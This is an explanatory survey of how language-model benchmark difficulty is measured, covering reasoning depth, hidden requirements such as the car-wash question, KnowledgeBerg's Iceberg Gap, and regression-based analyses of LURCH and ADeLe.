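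The depth of reasoning a question requires can also depend on the paragraphs supplied with it. When Min and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead their model, its F1 fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained the model on similar paragraphs, its F1 recovered to 60, apparently because it had learned new shortcuts.

*MuSiQue* (2021) constructed its questions more carefully. It started with a large pool of single-hop questions, joined pairs in which the answer to one appeared in the other, and kept the combinations that passed tests for connected reasoning. The resulting questions have reasoning graphs of various shapes, so two questions with the same number of hops can differ in depth.

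Shortcuts may help explain why some studies find almost no effect of depth. In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025) used recent research papers to generate 971 chemistry questions with one to four hops. When models received the relevant passages, they did slightly better on one-hop questions than on the rest, but their accuracy was nearly the same for two, three and four hops. Without the passages, the trend is unclear, because the main text reports no advantage for one-hop questions while the appendix describes accuracy falling as hops increase.

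One example asks which process uses a substance made from carbon dioxide to form "carboxylic acids and their derivatives". The intended chain runs from carbon dioxide to formic acid to carbonylation reactions. But the first sentence of the accompanying passage says that carbonylation reactions are a way to make carboxylic acids and their derivatives. A reader can find the answer by matching this phrase, without identifying formic acid.

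Question selection could also have made accuracy differ less between short and long questions. The researchers removed every question that all the models got wrong, to avoid ambiguous ones. If a larger share of the long questions was removed, accuracy would have risen most on long questions, where it was lowest. It is also possible that these models can easily follow a short chain once they have all the facts.

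### Answering without written reasoning

When a model has to answer immediately, its number of layers also limits how long the longest path can be. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next word. It can look up two independent facts in the same layers. If the second lookup depends on the first, the second has to happen in a later layer, so a long enough chain needs more layers than the model has.

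Yao and colleagues found evidence for this in small models that they trained from scratch on invented facts about people. In a model that could answer four-hop questions, information about the bridge entities appeared in order from earlier to later layers. They also proved a result suggesting that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops. Given enough training, the models reached 100% accuracy on two, three and four hops without writing any intermediate steps.

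The amount of training data the models needed grew much faster than the number of layers. In the larger of two datasets, three-hop questions took 10 times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions took 100 times as many. This was mainly because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of hops. With 20 relations at each hop, there are 400 two-hop combinations for each person and 160,000 four-hop combinations. When the researchers fixed the first two relations, the models learned four-hop questions from the original number of examples.

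Models with ordinary training rarely see so many examples of one kind of chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then tested them. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

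Much larger models have the same weakness, though they handle some chains well. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their written reasoning turned off. In artificial networks of points, the models could name a neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. If one-hop errors had simply compounded, two-hop accuracy would have been at least 98%. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

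The results were very different for chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions with two hops and at most 12% of questions with four or more, although they could recall every fact individually.

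*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that even when a model correctly identifies the bridge entity, its later layers often fail to use it. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid this problem by putting the bridge entity into the text and starting the next lookup from there. It may still combine several hops in one written step, which is another reason the number of written steps doesn't reveal a question's depth.

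KnowledgeBerg associates depth with application, the use of facts that a model already has. In the Wikidata results, however, adding a hop lowered accuracy far more when models had to recall the facts than when they could read them. Accuracy can therefore also fall with depth because models have trouble retrieving known facts in the middle of a chain.

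## Hidden complexity: when a question needs more than it shows

Hidden complexity is the gap between how simple a question looks and how much knowledge and inference it needs. The phrase can refer to short, ordinary wording, to a requirement that the question leaves unstated, or to a solver's failure to notice such a requirement. When a requirement is unstated, the solver has to work out which facts or steps matter.

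Short wording, an unstated requirement, and a solver's failure to notice that requirement don't always occur together. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" has only five words, but it's clear from them that the solver must find two speeds and compare them. A long question can leave out something essential, and a solver may notice an unstated requirement immediately. Anyone can check a question's wording, and whether it states its requirements, before running a model, so both can be difficulty factors. Failure to notice a requirement depends on the solver, so researchers can measure it only by testing that solver.

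### Questions with unstated steps

The best-known benchmark of questions with unstated steps is StrategyQA, which Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* It has 2,780 yes-or-no questions. The one in the title takes the same steps to answer as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" The solver finds out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compares the dates. These steps are explicit in the second question, but a solver given the first has to infer that the answer depends on dates.

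Geva and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for telling explicit questions from implicit ones. A question is explicit if someone can write out the steps using only the question's own words, their inflections and function words such as "the", and implicit if the steps need new content words. Two of the researchers independently classified 100 StrategyQA questions and on average judged 82 of them implicit, with substantial agreement.

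StrategyQA's questions average just under 10 words and about three steps, while HotpotQA's average 13.7 words. To keep StrategyQA difficult, the researchers discarded any question that at least four of five existing models answered correctly, or that all three models in a second group, trained on the questions collected so far, answered correctly. These filters removed more than half of the questions. StrategyQA is therefore hard for models partly because the researchers removed questions that models could answer, and low scores on it don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the unstated steps.

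People rarely had trouble working out the steps. When the researchers answered 100 questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia, they got 87% right, and their explanations matched the recorded strategy 86% of the time. They could ask to see the recorded steps but did so for only 14% of the questions. Most of their errors came from failing to find evidence.

The main model in the study, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. With the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, the model scored 70.7%. When the researchers also supplied the correct steps, it scored 72.0% by one method and 65.2% by another. Supplying the steps therefore added little or nothing once the model had the paragraphs.

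Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) studied the unstated part separately in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*. One example is "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?" They asked GPT-3 models to name the important things in each question and the relevant property of each, such as the book's year of publication. The largest model found 53% to 59% of the properties that annotators had listed, depending on the source of the questions. Given only the names of the things, without the question, it found 19% to 33%, so it was using the question and not just guessing the properties that people usually ask about.

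Giving the models the correct properties did not make their answers more accurate. Katz and colleagues conclude that inferring a question's unstated requirements is not the main difficulty, and that the main difficulty may instead be retrieving the facts and reasoning over them. However, their prompts asked for the properties directly and included 16 worked examples. The results show that these models could often identify an unstated requirement when asked for one, but a model may not do so when it is only asked to answer the question.

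A solver can also meet an unstated requirement by accident. *DevIntent* (2026) tested whether models' code met requirements that the researchers had removed from the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the stated requirement in 5.7% of its solutions. Of those that passed, 42.9% failed the first hidden requirement. The stated and hidden requirements were different, so the omission may not explain the entire gap. In one task, the hidden requirement was to return the results in ascending order, and every solution that passed the stated tests failed it. Another task, finding the prime factors of a number, had the same hidden requirement, and every solution met it because the usual method produces the factors in that order.

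### Testing whether a solver notices

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The question requires almost no knowledge and very little reasoning, so its difficulty lies in noticing this unstated requirement.

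As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk*, a model that always recommends driving will get the original question right even if it doesn't account for the need to bring the car. They therefore compare the question with a version in which the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is the better answer. A model that still recommends driving was probably not responding to that need in the original.

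Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. The two versions differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. A model's selectivity is how often it chooses the option the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, minus how often it chooses that option when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always chose that option would have perfect accuracy on the original questions and a selectivity of zero.

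| Test-taker | Chose the option when the requirement applied | Chose it when the requirement didn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the ten models when the requirement applied, but only fourth in selectivity. All ten models, as tested in July 2026, applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the benchmark. Models still often missed requirements of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly on 73% of these, compared with at least 92% for every other type.

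CORE-100 also separates the effect of stating a requirement from the effect of a longer question. One version adds a clause that states the requirement, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Another adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's grey fabric cover. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Stating the requirement helped most where models had been missing it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by no more than 7 for the other models.

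A model may take a hidden requirement into account only partly. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Driving is correct at every distance. Six of the models preferred walking when the car wash was near and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way when the destination was a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The need for the car made all seven models more inclined to drive, but it didn't outweigh a short distance for these six.

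A model can also notice a problem and leave it out of its answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, using requests with an unmentioned flaw. GPT-4o identified the flaw in its written reasoning 40.9% of the time but in its final answer only 17.7%. The open models showed little or no such gap. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested AI agents on things that users need but don't say. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Some of the failures may have come from missing a requirement and others from noticing it but not acting on it, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

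### How the Iceberg Gap works

KnowledgeBerg's Iceberg Gap is a number between 0 and 1 that combines surface simplicity (S), knowledge width (W) and reasoning depth (D). Zhang and colleagues intend it to be high when a question looks simple but requires many facts and many reasoning steps.

Surface simplicity combines four parts. Each part starts at 1, falls linearly to 0 at a fixed cap, and stays at 0 beyond it.

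| Part | What it measures | Cap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the question | 40 | 1/6 |
| Sentence length | Average tokens per sentence | 30 | 1/6 |
| Punctuation | Punctuation marks as a share of all characters | 8% | 1/6 |
| Predictability | Perplexity under GPT-2 | 1,000 | 1/2 |

Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts each token from the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this part "semantic simplicity", but it depends on how predictable the wording is, so a rare name can raise the perplexity of an easy question. The perplexity always comes from GPT-2, so an item's score is the same whichever model is being tested.

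The two Aristotle questions show that this measure has little to do with unstated steps. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has 6 tokens, counting the question mark, and 27 characters. Its first three parts are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.54, which average 0.73. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" has 9 tokens and 49 characters, and its parts are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.75, which average 0.74. The explicit question scores as slightly simpler even though it is longer, because its question mark is a smaller share of its characters. The GPT-2 part could separate the two questions, but only by how predictable their wording is.

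Zhang and colleagues then convert simplicity, logged width and depth to percentile ranks, so that they can combine quantities with different units. They pool the items from all the benchmarks and rank them on each quantity. An item with rank r among N items gets (r − 0.5)/N, and tied items share their average rank. An item with a W of 0.8 is therefore wider than about 80% of the pool. The Iceberg Gap is the geometric mean of the three percentile ranks:

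IG = (S × W × D)^(1/3)

If an item's ranks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their product is 0.504 and the item's Iceberg Gap is 0.80. An item with ranks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 looks simple and needs many facts but hardly any reasoning. The product of its ranks is 0.081, which gives an Iceberg Gap of 0.43, while their plain average would be 0.63.

Zhang and colleagues use a geometric mean because of this difference. They argue that a question has high hidden complexity only if it is wide, deep and simple on the surface. In a plain average, two high values can make up for a very low third one. A geometric mean reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An item with 0.4 on all three ranks has an Iceberg Gap of 0.40, so it still scores below the item with almost no depth. Using the lowest of the three ranks as the score would reverse that order, giving the first item 0.4 and the second 0.1.

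### Comparing benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 items from each of several benchmarks and compared the average Iceberg Gap. KnowledgeBerg had the highest average, 0.225. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, had the lowest, 0.055, probably in part because its problems contain most of the facts a solver needs. HotpotQA and some benchmarks of general factual questions had relatively high averages, while MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and SQuAD, a reading test, had lower ones.

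A language model estimated the widths and depths of the other benchmarks' items, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge risks circular reasoning. They used the same model and prompts for every benchmark, but this doesn't remove the main problem. A model that fails to notice a question's requirements will underestimate its width and depth, so the questions whose requirements are hardest to notice could receive some of the lowest scores.

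Some of KnowledgeBerg's lead may also come from measuring depth in two different ways. For the other benchmarks, a model estimates depth and is prompted to remove redundant steps, merge steps where it can and shorten chains. The published method takes KnowledgeBerg's depths directly from the programs used to write the questions, without this shortening.

*Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also relies on model output, using the knowledge that comes up during reasoning to estimate how much hidden reasoning a commonsense question needs. Accuracy differed by up to 24.8% between the resulting difficulty levels within one benchmark. However, this knowledge, like the number of steps a model writes, can reflect the model as well as the question.

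The reported averages also conflict with the formula, at least if the pool consists of the benchmarks in the comparison. The appendix describes the pool as "all benchmark items". Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the natural logarithm of a number spread evenly over that range averages −1. Ties can only raise this average. The logarithm of the Iceberg Gap is the mean of the logarithms of S, W and D:

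ln IG = (ln S + ln W + ln D) / 3

The average logarithm of the Iceberg Gap over the pool is therefore at least −1, however the three ranks are related. By Jensen's inequality, the average of positive numbers is at least as large as the exponential of their average logarithm, so the pool's average Iceberg Gap must be at least e^(−1), or about 0.37. If the three ranks were unrelated, it would be 0.42. At least one benchmark must have an average as high as the pool's, yet the highest reported average is 0.225. With 500 items per benchmark, sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

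One possible explanation is that the pool included many other items with much higher scores. Another is that the calculation differed from the published formula. Without the cube root, for example, three unrelated ranks would give an average of 0.125, which is within the reported range. This is only a guess. The April text doesn't discuss the conflict, and the abstract of the version that Zhang and colleagues published in July doesn't mention the Iceberg Gap. A missing cube root would change the benchmark averages but not the order of the questions.

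### Whether the score isolates hidden complexity

Zhang and colleagues use the Iceberg Gap to test awareness, the stage at which a model identifies which facts a question needs, and they report lower accuracy on items with higher scores. But the score includes width and depth, so sorting items by it partly sorts them by width and depth again. For two questions that look equally simple (S = 0.5), the Iceberg Gap is 0.27 if W and D are both 0.2, and 0.74 if both are 0.9. When the three ranks are unrelated, width and depth together account for two thirds of the variation in the logarithm of the score. A model that identified every requirement could therefore still do worse on high-scoring items because it had more facts to recall and more steps to complete.

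The score also doesn't reflect whether a question states its requirements. Zhang and colleagues say that in KnowledgeBerg "the question gives no indication that complete-set coverage is required", but their published examples don't fit this description well. The question about the alimentary tract begins "Using that validated SEER alimentary-tract closed set", and the railway question begins "Within the validated Indian Railways switch-assembly terminology set". Both refer to a particular set, though neither lists its members. The wording isn't especially short or ordinary either. The two questions have 19 and 28 words, excluding answer options, while StrategyQA's questions average fewer than 10.

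The car-wash question, by contrast, needs very few facts and almost no reasoning, so its W, D and Iceberg Gap would probably all be low. Yet most models missed its requirement. Li and colleagues cite a follow-up test in which only 5 of 53 models answered it correctly every time. Models can therefore miss what a question needs even when its Iceberg Gap is low.

A cleaner test would hold width and depth fixed and change only the wording. Researchers could write two versions of a question about the constellations, with the same list, operations, answer options and correct answer. One version would say that the answer depends on all 88 constellations, and the other would add an irrelevant clause of the same length. Because the versions are equally long, the difference in accuracy would show the effect of stating the requirement. Putting the full list in both prompts would keep gaps in recall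 from hiding that effect. KnowledgeBerg's existing questions allow only a rougher comparison. The four or so questions about each list have the same width but apply different operations, so a difference in accuracy could come from the reasoning as well as the wording.

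## How accuracy is broken down by difficulty factors

Once researchers have recorded a difficulty factor, such as width or depth, for every item, they can report how a model's accuracy varies with that factor. The simplest method is to sort the items into bins, such as two or three steps, four or five steps, and six or more, and calculate the accuracy in each. KnowledgeBerg reports accuracy curves of this kind. A binned breakdown shows how often a model succeeds on the items in each bin, without controlling for other differences between the items.

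### Accuracy per bin

A model's average accuracy depends partly on how many items the test has at each difficulty level. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1-405B averaged 62% on about 3,800 items whose main demand was knowledge of the natural sciences, rated from level 2 to level 5. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level 5 items to the test would lower the average to below 40%, but the model's accuracy at each level would stay the same.

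Small bins give unreliable results. When a model answers half the items in a bin correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 items and about 20 points for 25. Accuracy on two bins of 100 items has to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Adding factors makes the bins smaller. Three factors with four bins each produce 64 combinations, so KnowledgeBerg's 4,800 reasoning questions would average only 75 per combination, and some combinations would be almost empty.

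Bins can also be very uneven when a factor takes only a few values. Qin and colleagues divided LURCH's questions about long documents into thirds by reasoning depth, and put tied questions in the lower group. Because so many questions had the same depth, the lowest group contained 87% of the questions.

More seriously, bins may contain different kinds of items. LURCH's questions come from 17 existing datasets, some much harder than others. Besides depth, Qin and colleagues measured how much of each document is relevant evidence and how widely that evidence is spread. They counted how many of these three properties were above the median for the question's dataset. The table covers the questions with no extreme value on any of the three.

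| Properties above the median | Questions | Average score | Compared with the same models' average on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,212 | 87.9% | +2.2 points |
| One | 1,504 | 84.6% | +0.6 |
| Two | 1,328 | 86.2% | +0.1 |
| Three | 164 | 76.1% | −5.4 |

In the raw averages, questions with two demanding properties appear easier than questions with one, because the two groups contain different mixtures of datasets. This pattern disappears when each score is compared with the same model's average on the same dataset.

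### Regression and the linear logistic test model

Researchers use regression to compare items that differ in one factor but are alike in the others. They assume a formula for how the factors combine and use all the items to estimate its weights, instead of dividing the items into ever smaller groups.

A formula of this kind has been available in educational testing since 1973, when the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer introduced the linear logistic test model. It belongs to a tradition that von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, calls explanatory item response theory, in which the properties of an item account for its difficulty. For width and depth, the model could be

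difficulty = b₀ + b₁ × log₂(width) + b₂ × depth

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here b₀ is a constant called the intercept, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights of the two factors. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%.

Suppose the intercept is −1, each doubling of width adds 0.3 to the difficulty, and each step adds 0.4. An item with a width of 8 and a depth of 4 has three doublings and four steps, so its difficulty is −1 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 1.5. A model with an ability of 1 succeeds with probability σ(1 − 1.5), which is 38%. The table compares this item with some harder ones.

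| Item | Difficulty | Success at ability 1 | Success at ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 8, depth 4 | 1.5 | 38% | 92% |
| Width 16, depth 4 | 1.8 | 31% | 90% |
| Width 8, depth 5 | 1.9 | 29% | 89% |
| Width 88, depth 4 | 2.5 | 18% | 81% |

A fifth step adds 0.4 to the difficulty for both models, but it lowers the weaker model's accuracy by 9 percentage points and the stronger model's by only 3. The logistic curve is steepest near 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. A model whose accuracy falls faster with depth may therefore just be closer to the steep part of the curve, not more sensitive to depth.

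Accuracy on multiple-choice questions needs to be corrected for guessing. With ten options, a model that would get 38% of questions right without guessing also gets a tenth of the rest right by chance, which raises its accuracy to 44%. Without this correction, researchers will tend to underestimate the effect of difficulty on weak models, whose accuracy cannot fall much below the guessing rate.

Ordinary item response theory estimates a separate difficulty for every item, so it would need 4,800 estimates for KnowledgeBerg's reasoning questions. The linear logistic test model needs only three numbers in this example, the intercept and the two weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can also predict the difficulty of an item nobody has attempted. However, it treats all items with the same width and depth as equally hard. A list of 12 famous entries and a list of 12 obscure ones would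 have the same predicted difficulty unless the formula also included obscurity.

Zhou and colleagues note another limitation: the model gives each test-taker a single ability. If two language models both score 45%, one because of poor recall and the other because of poor reasoning, they get the same ability, so the estimate doesn't show what limits each one. To find that, researchers have to estimate the weights separately for each language model. Poor recall might then appear as a larger weight for width, and poor reasoning as a larger weight for depth.

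The formula also assumes that each unit of a factor changes the log-odds of success by the same amount, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Compounding errors don't follow this rule exactly. If every step succeeds 95% of the time, going from one step to two lowers the log-odds by 0.72, from two to four by 0.75, and from four to eight by 0.80. While success is common, each doubling of depth has about the same effect, so the logarithm of depth fits the formula better than depth itself. Once success is rare, each added step has about the same effect, so raw depth fits better.

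### A regression on long documents

Qin and colleagues used a regression like this in their October 2026 study of LURCH. They began with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17 sources, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without seeing the document. Three sources supply 71% of the remaining questions. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B) answered each question three times, and their average score was about 85%.

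Each question has three difficulty factors besides the length of its document:

- Evidence scope is the share of the document's tokens that belong to the evidence.
- Evidence dispersion is the share of the irrelevant tokens that lie between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Reasoning depth is the longest path of dependent steps, with lookups included.

Suppose a 100,000-token document contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each. One begins at token 20,001, and the other ends at token 60,000. The scope is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The stretch from the start of the first passage to the end of the last contains 39,000 of the document's 99,000 irrelevant tokens, so the dispersion is 0.39. Adding a third passage halfway between them would raise the scope to 1.5% but leave the dispersion almost unchanged, because the formula uses only the outer edges of the evidence. Two passages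 at opposite ends of a document have the maximum dispersion of 1, and so do ten passages spread evenly from end to end.

The median scope in LURCH is only 0.66%, and even this can overstate how much a solver has to read. Where a source didn't mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues had a model find it and then included the whole paragraph or table around each passage. A question that needs one number from a large table can therefore have a large scope.

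Their regression predicts the score of a model on a question as

σ(dataset baseline + model baseline + weighted sum of length, scope, dispersion and depth)

The model baseline corresponds to ability in the linear logistic test model. The dataset baseline accounts for some datasets being harder than others, so the weights reflect differences between questions within a dataset. All four factors enter as logarithms. To express the weights in familiar units, Qin and colleagues calculated how much the predicted score changes when a factor rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its dataset while the others stay the same.

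| Factor | Change in score, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Document length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of these effects. But the effects are small. Moving from a fairly low to a fairly high value of any one factor lowers a score of about 85% by one or two percentage points.

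Scope seems to matter most when the effects are averaged over all 17 datasets, but depth matters most when the average covers only the nine datasets where the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth differ. In the other eight, the two percentiles are the same, so each dataset adds a change of zero to the average for depth. Across the nine, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a factor lowers the score predicted by the same regression by 3.02 points for depth, 2.72 for scope, 2.12 for length and 0.77 for dispersion.

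The average for all four models also doesn't describe each of them. When Qin and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each model, greater scope was associated with lower scores for three of them but with higher scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 1.55 points (0.42 to 2.68). The way the questions were chosen may explain this. For sources without marked evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the passages, and a question stayed in the benchmark only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly all three times. This may have removed many of the broad questions that Gemini models tend to get wrong. Alternatively, some evidence may be repetitive, so that more of it gives a model more chances to find the same fact. Qin and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

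The filter could also have weakened the effect of depth. If Gemini 3.7 Flash failed a question because the reasoning was too long, the filter dropped the question even though the evidence was complete.

#### Whether the factors make each other worse

An additive formula leaves out interactions. Qin and colleagues tested for these by adding terms that multiply document length by each of the other factors. Going from a fairly short to a fairly long document lowered the predicted score by 2.01 points when the evidence was widely spread and by 1.13 points when it was close together. The drop was 1.64 points when scope was high and 0.75 points when it was low. The logistic curve can produce such differences without any interaction, because a question that is already harder lies on a steeper part of the curve. But the curve's shape would account for differences of only 0.10 points for spread and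 0.16 points for scope, so most of each gap must have another source.

Performance degraded more when evidence was dispersed than when it was localised, but the difference was less than one point, which hardly justifies the contrast in the paper's abstract between degrading "sharply" and staying "relatively stable". The estimate for length and depth together was too uncertain to show an interaction.

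The abstract also reports that questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with an extreme value on just one. The 164 questions in the first group scored 5.4 points below the models' usual level, and the 345 in the second scored 2.8 points below it, but the uncertainty is large enough that the real difference between the groups could be zero. The additive regression predicted the first group's low scores to within 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. So each property may add difficulty without increasing the effect of the others.

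Questions in the top group for both dispersion and depth scored 8.0 points below the usual level, much worse than the other combinations. However, 62% of them come from SciTrek, a dataset in which models count, sort and compare details from several scientific articles. Among questions with widely spread evidence, the deepest scored 6.7 points lower than the shallowest, but the gap was 0.8 points without SciTrek. The pattern may therefore reflect the counting and sorting that SciTrek requires more than any general difficulty in reasoning over scattered evidence. Qin and colleagues treat it only as a candidate for further study.

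#### How much the factors help to predict

A factor can have a clear statistical effect and still be of little use for prediction. To test how well the regression predicts scores, Qin and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the questions and predicted scores on the rest, repeating this until every question had been predicted. They measured error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily.

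Knowing only which dataset a question came from reduced the cross-entropy error by 4.51% compared with always predicting the average score. Adding the model and the document length brought the reduction to 5.83%, and adding scope, dispersion and depth brought it to 6.38%. Those last three factors removed 0.58% of the error that remained before they were added. These percentages look small partly because cross-entropy would not reach zero even with perfect predictions. But length, scope, dispersion and depth together, without the dataset or model, reduced the error by only 0.74%, far less than the dataset name alone, so these factors don't measure most of what makes one LURCH dataset harder than another.

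Qin and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. They suggest a direct test in which researchers change the text around the evidence but keep the evidence and the reasoning the same.

### Curves that hold other demands down

Regression adjusts for other factors by assuming a formula. Another way to adjust for them is to leave out items on which some other factor is likely to be the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues do this in ADeLe, the rating scales described earlier (preprint 2025; *Nature* 2026).

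They assembled 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one on 18 scales. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a consensus reached by five people. Fifteen language models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, attempted all the items. These models are now old, so the results may not describe newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues calculate accuracy at each level of a scale using "dominant" slices. At level 4, for example, they use only the items rated 4 on that scale and no higher than 4 on any other. They use these slices because almost no items require a single ability, such as logical reasoning, and nothing else. Covering every combination of ratings is also impractical, since 18 scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations.

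An item rated 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and lower for everything else counts towards the natural science curve at level 4. It does not count towards the logical reasoning curve, because a model that failed it might well have failed for lack of scientific knowledge.

They then fit a falling logistic curve to the model's accuracy at each level. A model's ability is the area under this curve, which is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3, so it would be expected to answer about half of the items at that level correctly. Each curve is meant to show how demanding an item can be on one scale before the model fails half the time, provided no other demand is higher.

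#### What the rule leaves uncontrolled

The rule limits the other demands but doesn't hold them constant. The limit rises along the curve, from 2 at level 2 to 5 at level 5. If items that need harder reasoning also need more knowledge, the reasoning curve will fall partly because the knowledge demand is rising. An item rated 4 for both counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it for lack of knowledge also gets a lower reasoning score.

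Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions, for example, has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. A dominant slice can do little to separate demands that are so strongly correlated.

Zhou and colleagues also fit each curve with an imaginary point at level 20, where no items were tested. They set accuracy there to zero and give the point half of the total weight. This makes every curve fall, even if the real accuracies are flat or rising. On spatial reasoning, for example, accuracy did not fall as ratings rose among the items where that demand was dominant, which they attribute to a shortage of suitable items. The imaginary point also affects abilities above 5, because the collection has no separate levels beyond that.

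Even so, the curves show differences that an average would hide. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, and at recognising which information is relevant. The relevance scale resembles KnowledgeBerg's awareness stage. Unlike the Iceberg Gap, it is rated separately from the amount of knowledge and reasoning an item needs. The two kinds of model also differed in other ways, so the curves don't show how much of the improvement came from written reasoning.

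#### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which items a model will answer correctly. For each model they trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They evaluated the forest by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen item the model answered wrongly. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

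Three of the 19 numbers are what Zhou and colleagues call extraneous factors, because they make an item harder or easier without changing the abilities it is meant to test:

- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. A model may have memorised the answer to a typical item.
- Volume is based on the logarithm of the time that a competent person needs to read and complete the item.
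- Unguessability is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. It is 75% for an ordinary question with four options.

The table shows AUROC averaged across the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily. The bottom row uses only GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty, from 1 to 5.

| Information used to predict | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
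|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 without the extraneous factors | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The 3 extraneous factors alone | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A random forest that uses all 19 ratings predicts success well even on tasks it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It matched the random forest on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but did slightly worse on new ones, scoring 0.79. Training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. On entirely new benchmarks, the 19 ratings have a fairly small advantage over a single difficulty rating.

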